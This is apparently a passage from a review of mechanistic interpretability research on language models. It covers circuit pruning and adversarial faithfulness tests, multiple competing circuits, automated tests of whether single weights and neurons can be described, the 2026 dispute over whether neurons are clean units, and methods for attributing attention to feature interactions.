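In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of pruning on a language model with 67 million parameters. Their nodes are pieces of weight matrices, each the product of one column and one row. The pieces of each matrix add up to the original, apart from a small remainder. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They pruned the model for this one prediction, first in the ordinary way and then with random and adversarial removals.

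| What happens to the parts outside the circuit | Ordinary pruning: 6 parts | Adversarial pruning: 150 parts |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Removed by random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Removed by an adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The circuit with six parts passes the random test, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem. A better sign of it is that the circuit gives "her" a much higher probability than the model does. The six parts match the two strongest paths in the larger circuit almost exactly. One path carries the information that the princess is female, and the other responds to the verb and favours a pronoun. The same six parts also produce "her" after "The lady lost". According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the circuit leaves out what stops other paths in the model from predicting different words. A reader could use this circuit to learn where the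 information about gender travels, but not to explain why the model chooses "her".

The larger circuit is more faithful, but it has 25 times as many parts. Bushnaq and colleagues trace its two main paths and don't try to explain the rest. The circuit is also incomplete, since the adversary still lowers the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443.

An adversary can also be so strong that it breaks a faithful circuit by combining small random effects that never combine in normal use. One safeguard is to require the same removals for a whole batch of inputs. Even with this restriction, the result depends heavily on the length of the search. When Bushnaq and colleagues tested their division of the whole model into parts, the divergence from the model's output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. They have no general rule for how much robustness to require, but suggest that an explanation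 should at least survive the removals researchers expect to make in practice.

### Many circuits, and many readings of one circuit

These checks compare one circuit with the model, but several circuits might pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran each possible subgraph by itself and found 85 that made no errors.

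Each of these circuits also had many possible interpretations. Méloux and colleagues tried to describe every neuron as a logic gate by choosing a cut-off above which its value counts as true. Suppose a neuron has the value 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true, and 2 when both are. With a cut-off of 0.5 it computes OR, and with a cut-off of 1.5 it computes AND. Both descriptions fit its values exactly, and each leads to a different account of the neurons after it. The 85 circuits averaged 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

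Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network also produced many explanations. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 places where one or the other matched perfectly, even when they changed the network's internal values to check whether its output changed as the algorithm predicted. Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of circuit readings rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues question rejecting an entirely different candidate because it has one more node.

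Language models have the first of these problems, multiple circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete sentences with the right one of two names, and penalised edges that an earlier circuit had used. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, chose the right name every time but shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. In 20 runs without the penalty, 6,560 edges appeared in at least one circuit, and 20 of those appeared in every circuit.

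These numbers may make the circuits seem more independent than they are. The circuits from 20 runs with the penalty had only 11 edges in common, but the model chose the right name more than 90% of the time with these 11 alone, and 86.7% of the time with just three of them. Chen and colleagues reply that the three are not essential, because they could find good circuits without them after splitting the task into two groups by the order of the names. This shows that other routes exist, but it also suggests that the circuits were handling two tasks rather than one.

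### Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

Different lists of edges may describe the same computation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits found by two methods for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), while circuits found by one of those methods for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Overlap evidently depends heavily on the search method.

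In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether different circuits do different things. The model sees five words, followed by a target word and ten unrelated words. It then sees the first five words again and has to produce the target. The rule is the same in all five conditions, but four conditions each use words from a different frequency band in the training data, and the fifth mixes words from all four bands. They extracted 75 circuits, from three runs of each condition in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

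Circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. But repeated runs on the same band differed almost as much, with overlaps of 0.80 and 0.39. To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues took the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in just one. The added edges helped the other conditions 81 to 97% as much as their own, so they showed little specialisation. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

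The method can detect real differences. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying an answer from the prompt or recalling it from a memorised table, and confirmed that six of them used different components for each rule. In those six, the circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement in the Pythia models had much the same result as the copying task.

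This makes Méloux and colleagues' finding about multiple circuits less troubling, because two circuits with few edges in common may be samples from one redundant computation rather than rival explanations. Their finding that multiple algorithms can fit one circuit is a more serious problem for someone who wants to understand the circuit, and Makou and colleagues didn't test for it. They also present their results as evidence that multiple valid circuits occur beyond toy networks.

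Makou and colleagues' conclusion also applies only to conditions where the circuits transfer. Drori's right and wrong circuits came from the same model and the same prompts, yet gave opposite answers on same-gender prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits from one variant of a task on other variants, and they were faithful in fewer than half of the pairs. Makou and colleagues changed only word frequency, while these studies changed the form of the prompt, which may require a different computation.

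### What to ask for before interpreting a circuit

A reader should first check whether everything outside the circuit was set to zero, to an average or to values from another prompt, and whether normalisation was frozen. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) replaced removed edges with values from an altered prompt. When it used averages instead, two circuits for completing code documentation scored 0.00, while a third still scored 0.92. A reader should also check whether the test removed every edge outside the circuit, because many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any node in the circuit. In experiments by Makou and colleagues, keeping these edges raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points.

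The next thing to request is a comparison with the full model:

- The values of each node in both the pruned and the full model, on the same prompts. If they differ, a description based on the pruned model may be wrong.
- Results on prompts that separate the proposed rule from other rules that fit the pruning data, including prompts on which the full model makes mistakes.
- The size of the smallest circuit that the same method finds for a nonsense task. If it is close to the size of the real circuit, small size is weak evidence.
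- The worst result under adversarial removal, with the number of search steps and any limits on the adversary.

The pruning target also affects how similar the resulting circuits are. With one pruning method, Chen and colleagues found that the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.06 when the circuits only had to get the task right, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The second target gave larger circuits, but it leaves less room for a circuit that gets the right answer by a different method from the model's.

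Finally, the circuit should come from more than one run. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three, keeping the edges that appear in most of them. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) prunes one attribution graph under many settings and keeps only the edges that survive every time. The resulting graph is about 40 times smaller than the graph of all edges that survive at least once. But requiring complete agreement can remove too many edges. In the largest model that Makou and colleagues studied, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy.

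## Finding out whether each node has a role that can be described

A circuit can pass all of these checks even if nobody can describe what its nodes do. To find out whether a node has a describable role, researchers collect inputs on which it matters, and a person or a language model writes down what those inputs have in common. The researchers then test whether the description predicts the node's behaviour on inputs that weren't used to write it.

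The last step is necessary because plausible descriptions are easy to produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that sparse autoencoders and even tests that intervene on a network can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to predict social emotions, because it did not correct for the number of places searched. Someone who looks at a node's 20 strongest inputs and is free to choose any description that fits them runs a similar risk.

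In the first large-scale tests of this kind, automatically written explanations matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 with a correlation of at least 0.8, according to the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). The explanations for the vast majority of neurons did not match as well.

### Testing a single weight

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test the smallest part of a network, a single weight. They ask when the weight matters across the model's whole training distribution, not just on one task. A weight is an edge, not a node, in Gao and colleagues' graphs, but the same steps would work for a neuron.

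1. Set the weight to zero and run the model on a body of text. At every token, measure how much its prediction of the next token differs from that of the unaltered model.
2. Keep the tokens with the largest differences, enough of them to account for 90% of the total.
3. Show these tokens, each with up to eight tokens of context on either side, to a language model (Gemini 3 Flash). It writes a short Python function that returns true or false for any token in a text. Repeat this to get 100 candidate functions.
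4. Score each function by turning the weight on and off as the function directs, and keep the best one.

The score depends on the model's average loss in four conditions. Let $\mathrm{CE}_0$ be the loss with the weight always on and $\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing$ the loss with it always off, so that the weight's whole effect is $\Delta\mathrm{CE} = \mathrm{CE}_\varnothing - \mathrm{CE}_0$. Let $\mathrm{CE}_f$ be the loss with the weight on only where the function $f$ returns true, and $\mathrm{CE}_{\neg f}$ the loss with it on only where $f$ returns false. Then

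$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_f - \mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta\mathrm{CE}}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\neg f} - \mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta\mathrm{CE}}$$

$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\ 1 - \text{inverse})$$

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010. With the weight on only where the function returns true, the loss is 2.0001, so the recovery is 0.9. With the weight on only where it returns false, the loss is 2.0008, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75, so this one passes.

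The function must also return true for at least one token and at most half of them. Without the upper limit, a function that always returned true would get a perfect score while giving no information about the weight. A function that returned true at random for a share $p$ of the tokens would score about $p$, so the limit keeps random guessing from scoring much above 0.5.

One weight in Gao and colleagues' model passes easily. Its function checks whether the token is "import" or "from", which Python uses to load other code, and has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

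Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models. They cut each body of text into 12 slices and used one to write and choose a weight's function, another to test it once, and the other ten to test it repeatedly. To count toward the robust rate, their strictest result, a weight's average score over the ten slices had to reach 0.75 and be reliably above what an uninterpretable weight might get by chance.

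| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new slice | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues (sparse) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori (sparse) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori (dense) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The robust rates for sparse models are lower than the 12 to 31% reported in the paper's abstract, and that range doesn't match any of these columns.

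Sparsity raised the pass rate. In the best comparison, between Drori's two models with the same architecture and training text, a nonzero weight in the sparse model was about six times as likely to pass as one in the other. This is partly because sparse models have more weights with a large individual effect, which are easier to describe. But sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size.

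But 85% of the nonzero weights in one sparse model and 90% in the other failed the robust test. Even among the weights with large effects, only about a quarter passed. The weights in a circuit are not a random sample of the model's weights, so a larger share of them could pass. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored the input weights of two neurons that detect quotation marks in Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit. Several scored above 0.9, but one scored 0.34.

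### What failing the test doesn't prove

A weight can fail because its effect is too small to measure. If removing it changes the average loss by less than a millionth, numerical noise can determine the score.

It can also fail because the Python functions are too limited. They work from nearby tokens, so they can't express whether a phrase refers to a person. One weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to predict a closing quotation mark too early. Whether it matters depends on whether a string is open, which the current token alone doesn't show. The best score was −0.98, a clear failure, when the functions could use only the current token, but the same weight passed with 0.83 when they could look back up to eight tokens.

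The pass rate also depends on which language model writes the functions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried four, and the pass rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points, with stronger models scoring higher. The networks ranked in the same order with all four, so the comparison between sparse and dense networks is more reliable than any single pass rate.

Even functions that pass predict only when a weight matters, not what it does then, so a perfect score establishes only half of what an interpretable unit needs. Some of the functions are also hard to call descriptions. One checks whether the token is "th", "ode" or "b", which may predict the weight's effect very well without showing what the three tokens have in common.

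A label based on the words that most activate a neuron can leave out much of what its weights do. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron is most active on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced", so a researcher would probably label it a speech-verb detector. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined its 20 most influential input weights. Six respond to speech verbs, seven to commas and full stops, and three to more specific patterns. Three others lower the neuron's activity on verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and one lowers it on "would" and "could". Not all of these readings passed the test. The weight for "would" and "could" had a recovery of only 0.27, and its label relies partly on the weights around it. "Speech-verb detector" may be enough for some purposes, but predicting what the neuron does on "she thought" would require knowing about the other weights.

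### People's ratings of neurons and features

Marks and colleagues asked people to describe nodes and rate their interpretability from 0 to 100. For each node, the raters saw the tokens on which it was most active, the predictions that changed most when the researchers ablated it, and some example passages.

| How the researchers chose the nodes | Neurons | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
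| The 30 with the largest effect on verb agreement across a relative clause | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| The 30 with the largest effect on a classifier of professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Features got higher ratings than neurons in every row. Features that mattered for a task also got higher ratings than random features, but neurons that mattered got about the same ratings as random neurons. So choosing the nodes that matter most for a task isn't enough to get clear nodes. It seems to help only when the units are fairly clear to begin with.

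These ratings measure how clear a node seemed, and Marks and colleagues don't report whether the written descriptions predicted anything on new text. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, who may be better at interpreting features than most people. A common mistake was to label a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", when its real pattern was grammatical, such as plural nouns. A rater could presumably be confident in such a label and rate the feature highly.

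Marks and colleagues use "neuron" broadly, for any single coordinate of the model's activations, whether or not it comes straight after a nonlinear function. Arora and colleagues found much smaller circuits with MLP neurons than with MLP outputs, so the two may also differ in clarity. The low ratings are therefore weak evidence about MLP neurons in particular.

Even a node with a clear label may explain little about a prediction. One group applied the method of Marks and colleagues to GPT-2 small and, for each of five prompts, looked at the feature with the largest effect on the model's next word. They labelled each feature by the words it made more likely.

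| Prompt | Model's top prediction | Label of the top feature |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | Closing brackets; forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | Surnames of various Michaels |
| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | Computer code |

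The group judged that only the features for brackets and "question" matched the prediction. This seems a little strict for the basketball prompt, where a feature for the surnames of people named Michael explains part of the answer. But when the group followed the strongest connections back from each of the two matching features, they found only two features with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations. Five prompts are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show why a reader needs more than a label for each node. The features were often relevant to the prompt, yet the group still couldn't tell why the model made its prediction.

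### Whether removing connections makes units clearer

If useless connections obscure what a unit does, removing them should make the unit easier to describe. Frankle and Bau tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier, in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019). They removed 20% of the weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, trained the network again, and repeated this many times.

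Frankle and Bau tested each unit by comparing the parts of images where it was most active with the parts that a reference dataset labels as a certain colour, texture, object or scene. They counted a unit as interpretable if the overlap, the area in both divided by the area in either, was more than 0.05 for some concept. Among 2,048 units in the later layers, the number of interpretable ones stayed about the same until pruning left only 16.8% of the weights. With further pruning, both that number and the network's accuracy fell. Frankle and Bau concluded that pruning neither harmed interpretability nor improved it. But 0.05 is a low threshold, and counting the units above it would not reveal whether those units had become easier to interpret.

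*Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (von Rad and Seuffert, 2024) found a similar result for GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), the image network in *Zoom In*. It used an automated interpretability score, which is high when the images that strongly activate a unit look alike. The correlation between this score and the share of weights removed was only 0.092.

They also found reasons to doubt the score. Some pruned networks scored highly even though their accuracy was as low as 0.1%. Those scores could still be right, because a network that can only tell colours apart might have very clear units and still be useless for naming objects. The result for the last layer was stranger. Each unit there stands for one class of image and should be easy to interpret, but these units had consistently low scores, and those that recognised their class well scored no higher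 than those that recognised it badly.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, removed a different kind of connection. They trained text classifiers whose attention gave many positions a weight of exactly zero. If a model attends to only three positions, the three words there did not necessarily decide the outcome, because the vector at each position already contains information from other words. Meister and colleagues measured how widely the influence on each vector was spread over the input, from 0 for a single word to 1 for all words equally. For transformers classifying IMDb film reviews, this spread was 0.76 with ordinary attention and 0.72 with sparse attention, so sparse attention barely helped to trace a vector back to particular words.

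As attention became sparser, it agreed less with separate estimates of which words mattered. Meister and colleagues suggest the model may respond to sparse attention by spreading information across more positions. They also write that the influence of words on the final answer became more spread out, but the correlations they report have the opposite sign, so this part of their case is uncertain.

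More recent work gives some reason to think that sparsity can help if it is strong enough and in place during training. Frankle and Bau's network began to lose accuracy with about 10% of its weights left. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested sparse models in which only 1 to 2% of the weights are nonzero, and these had far more describable weights than the dense models. The neurons in *Sparse Transformer* were also easier to predict from a description than those in a dense model, though the sparse model limits how many neurons can be active, not how many connections they have. These results don't directly contradict the older ones, because the networks, units and tests were all different. Nobody seems to have run the same test of unit clarity on both pruned and sparsely trained versions of one language model.

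The objection from Meister and colleagues still applies to newer work on sparse attention, such as Draye and colleagues', because a link between two positions shows where a head gets its information but not which earlier words shaped that information.

Pruning a finished model to find a circuit leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't make a unit clearer in the full model. It can only select units that were already clear, or make other units appear clear by holding their neighbours constant, as happened with some of Drori's nodes.

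### The dispute over neurons

If superposition is common, neurons are the wrong units to describe, and researchers need something like autoencoder features instead. Nick Cammarata rejected this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. He had helped write *Zoom In* and now works at the AI company Goodfire.

Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from InceptionV1, where almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with now-standard architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in much smaller versions covered broader categories, so that one might respond to many kinds of car, but they still didn't combine unrelated things. Cammarata also now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both,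 according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). *Zoom In* had ruled out that type of shared feature.

From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata roughly estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron with an unrelated job at each pole would count as two clean units. Cammarata warns that the numbers also depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one thing, and advises against relying on a single score.

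Cammarata thinks apparent mixtures arise most often because neurons extend to related patterns as they learn. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains why one neuron detects all three and makes the combination less arbitrary. But anyone predicting the neuron's activity still has to know all three.

The essay drew both enthusiasm and criticism. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that it stretches the word "readable" too far. The article also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

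*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with a more systematic study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends every token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero at each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

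Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect. This standard differs from the one behind the word "polysemantic", which is whether a neuron's inputs resemble each other. The researchers argue that inputs can look unrelated until someone understands what the neuron does with them, but they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

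Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in several ways:

- A language model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A simulation based on the description replaced the neuron's strong activations. It recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that any simulation could have recovered.
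- Working from a description, a language model wrote new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is impressive, because the description had to be good enough for a model to create strong new examples, not just recognise existing ones. The 95% is less informative, because it is easy to tell a passage about the Titanic from random text. A harder test would use passages about other ships. The simulation is a better test, since it resembles the recovery score of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, but it covers only strong activations. Those are a reasonable place to start, because Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd, but a description may still miss what the neuron does the rest of the time.

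*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports the case for neurons with evidence from other models. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also on text about the Gospel writer John. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An existing automated description, based on when the neuron is active, doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. This doesn't rule out neurons that add one concept on one occasion and an unrelated one on another.

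Describing some behaviours may require a larger unit than the neuron. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on 10.3% of held-out prompts, groups of at most 128 neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B were necessary and sufficient for the behaviour being tested. These groups handled tasks such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. For the other prompts, the method found no such group.

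Two replies on LessWrong, an online forum, question how far Goodfire's results extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a description is most valuable in unfamiliar situations, and asks for tests on nonsense text, malicious prompts, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The same concern applies to the work of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, whose new slices came from the same kind of text as the original slice.

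inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, questions the sparsity result. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting its neurons, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons and not 7.8%. A better way of ranking the neurons reduces this to 12% for the same increase in loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them, and sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm had nearly the same effect. Much of the apparent clarity there may come from the router. This is untested in Goodfire's model, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job.

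The reply also measured how the number of necessary neurons changes with model size, using the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts are for predicting any kind of text, and a circuit for one narrow task could be much smaller. Still, even with a correct description of every neuron in the largest model, a reader would have to consider about 286,000 of them for a single token.

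## Following how the nodes act on one another

Even a correct description of every node leaves open how the nodes combine. A circuit with six edges is enough to show this. It has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and three other nodes:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

ReLU is a common nonlinear function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Both inputs have edges to $h_1$ and $h_2$, which have edges to $y$.

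| $a$ | $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The nodes are easy to label. Node $h_1$ is active when at least one input is on, and $h_2$ is active when both are. The output $y$ is 1 when exactly one input is on, so it is the XOR of the inputs.

Turning $a$ on raises $y$ from 0 to 1 when $b$ is off and lowers it from 1 to 0 when $b$ is on. If the four combinations of $a$ and $b$ are equally common, the average effect of $a$ is zero, even though nobody can work out $y$ without knowing $a$. A researcher who kept the nodes with the largest average effect on $y$ would therefore discard $a$. Measuring accuracy instead would prevent this mistake, because fixing $a$ at its average of 0.5 makes $y$ equal 0.5 in every case. But $a$ and $b$ would get the same accuracy score, and the researcher couldn't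 tell from either score that the effect of each input depends on the other.

MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, also use XOR as an example, and they give a way to measure the dependence. Start with the output, subtract what each input explains by itself, and correct for having subtracted the overall average twice:

$$I(a,b) = y(a,b) - \mathbb{E}_{a'}[y(a',b)] - \mathbb{E}_{b'}[y(a,b')] + \mathbb{E}[y]$$

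For $a=1$ and $b=0$, the interaction is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. On their own, $a$ and $b$ each contribute zero, so $y$ is its average plus an interaction of 0.5 or −0.5.

MacLeod and colleagues point out that anyone who doesn't measure interactions is assuming that they are zero. Measuring all of them takes a lot of computation, since even the 156-node graph of GPT-2 small has 12,090 pairs of nodes and 620,620 triples. A quicker check is to ablate several components together and compare the result with the sum of their separate effects. If the two differ, the components interact, though the check doesn't show which ones. If they match, there may be no interactions, or the interactions may cancel out. The joint effect would differ from the sum for some attention heads, such as "backup" heads, which copy a name into the answer mainly when the heads that usually do so don't.

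### What makes effects depend on context

In a transformer, attention creates interactions in two ways. A head's score for a position is the product of a query and a key, so a feature in the key matters only if the query contains something that responds to it. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, so each position's weight also depends on the other positions' scores. If two positions both have a score of 0, each gets a weight of 0.5, and raising the first score to 2 raises its weight to 0.88. But if the second position has a score of 5, the same change raises the first weight only from 0.007 to 0.05.

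Many recent models, including Llama 3.1, also have gated MLPs, where each neuron's value is the product of two numbers, one of them the output of a nonlinear function. A feature that raises one number has no effect if the other is zero, and it lowers the product if the other is negative. Normalisation is a third source of interactions, because anything that makes the residual stream larger weakens every other contribution.

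### Freezing the nonlinear steps

The usual remedy is to run the model on one input, record what these operations did, and treat that as constant. Each node's contribution is then a simple multiple of its value, and the contributions add up. Arora and colleagues use these rules for Llama:

| Operation | Formula | What they hold constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | $x_i \,/\, \sqrt{\epsilon+\overline{x^2}}$ | The divisor |
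| SiLU, the nonlinear function in the gated MLPs | $x\cdot\sigma(x)$ | The factor $\sigma(x)$, which is between 0 and 1 |
| Attention | $\sum_k A_{qk}v_k$ | The attention weights $A_{qk}$ |

Arora and colleagues also need a rule for products. If a neuron multiplies 3 by 4, multiplying each factor by its slope gives each a credit of 12, for a total of 24, which is twice the neuron's actual value. They halve the slopes, so each factor gets 6 and the total is 12. These changes do not affect the model's output on the chosen input, and they test the resulting circuits on the original model.

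However, the edges describe only that input. In the six-edge circuit, freezing means recording whether $h_1$ and $h_2$ are active. With $a$ on and $b$ off, only $h_1$ is active, so the frozen circuit is $y = a + b$ and $a$ contributes +1. With both inputs on, it is $y = 2 - a - b$ and $a$ contributes −1. Each formula gives the right output for its own input, but using the first to predict the output when $b$ is turned on gives 2, while the real output is 0. With both inputs off, the frozen circuit is $y = 0$, and neither input seems to matter.

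Freezing attention also leaves out why the model attended where it did, a limitation researchers still commonly accept. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) holds attention, normalisation and the MLPs' nonlinear functions constant when it builds its graphs. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, acknowledges that its graph shows where information flows through attention but not why the model attends there, and leaves that harder problem to future work.

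### Explaining where attention goes

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found that for many prompts, earlier attribution graphs left out the main thing the researchers wanted to explain. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and breaks off after a second "Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". An earlier attribution graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to this prediction. The edge is correct, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

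Their method multiplies out the attention score. Suppose a sparse autoencoder describes the residual stream at the attending position as features $\mathbf{v}_i$ with activities $f_i$, and at the attended position as features $\mathbf{v}_j$ with activities $g_j$. Then

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} f_i\,g_j\;\mathbf{v}_i^\top W_{QK}\,\mathbf{v}_j \;+\; \text{terms for constants and errors}$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term in the sum belongs to a pair of features, so a reader can see which combinations draw the head's attention. For each edge in the graph, Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes.

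In the Aunt Sally example, the heads seemed to search both for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for names of aunts and uncles on "Sally", but only where they affected these heads' attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts instead.

Another of their examples resembles the six-edge circuit. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the graph had strong edges from fairly similar features on the word "banana", but the answers differed because different heads carried those edges. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another group when they don't. Pairing "banana" with "yellow" raises the first group's scores and lowers the second's, while pairing it with "red" does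 the opposite. The effect of "yellow" therefore depends on the noun, which a label for "yellow" alone can't show. Changing a yellow feature to a red one in the heads' queries was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

The method explains the scores but not the competition between positions that follows. To learn why a head didn't attend to a word, someone must still check the negative terms by hand. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to whichever option has a "correct answer" feature, but they couldn't fully trace how the model determined which option was correct because the path led to error nodes. Gao and colleagues add that many heads usually share an edge, so the result is seldom a simple circuit.

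Bushnaq and colleagues try to avoid the problem of shared edges by splitting the query and key matrices into pieces that can span several heads. In their small language model, one query piece is active on some linking verbs, such as forms of "be". Together with one key piece, it detects "it" followed by such a verb. The same query piece does mostly the same job with a second key piece.

If 100 features are active at each of two positions, there are 10,000 possible pairs. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives some reason to expect that most of them don't matter. In an example text, few pairs of features noticeably affected the attention score, and one pair had a much stronger effect than the rest.

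Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start instead with a feature that the researcher suspects is important:

1. Collect queries, each with one key that matches it on this feature and one key that doesn't. Keep everything else about the two keys the same.
2. Multiply every coordinate of the query by every coordinate of the key, and average the results separately for matching and non-matching keys.
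3. Subtract one average from the other. What remains shows the directions through which the feature affects attention.

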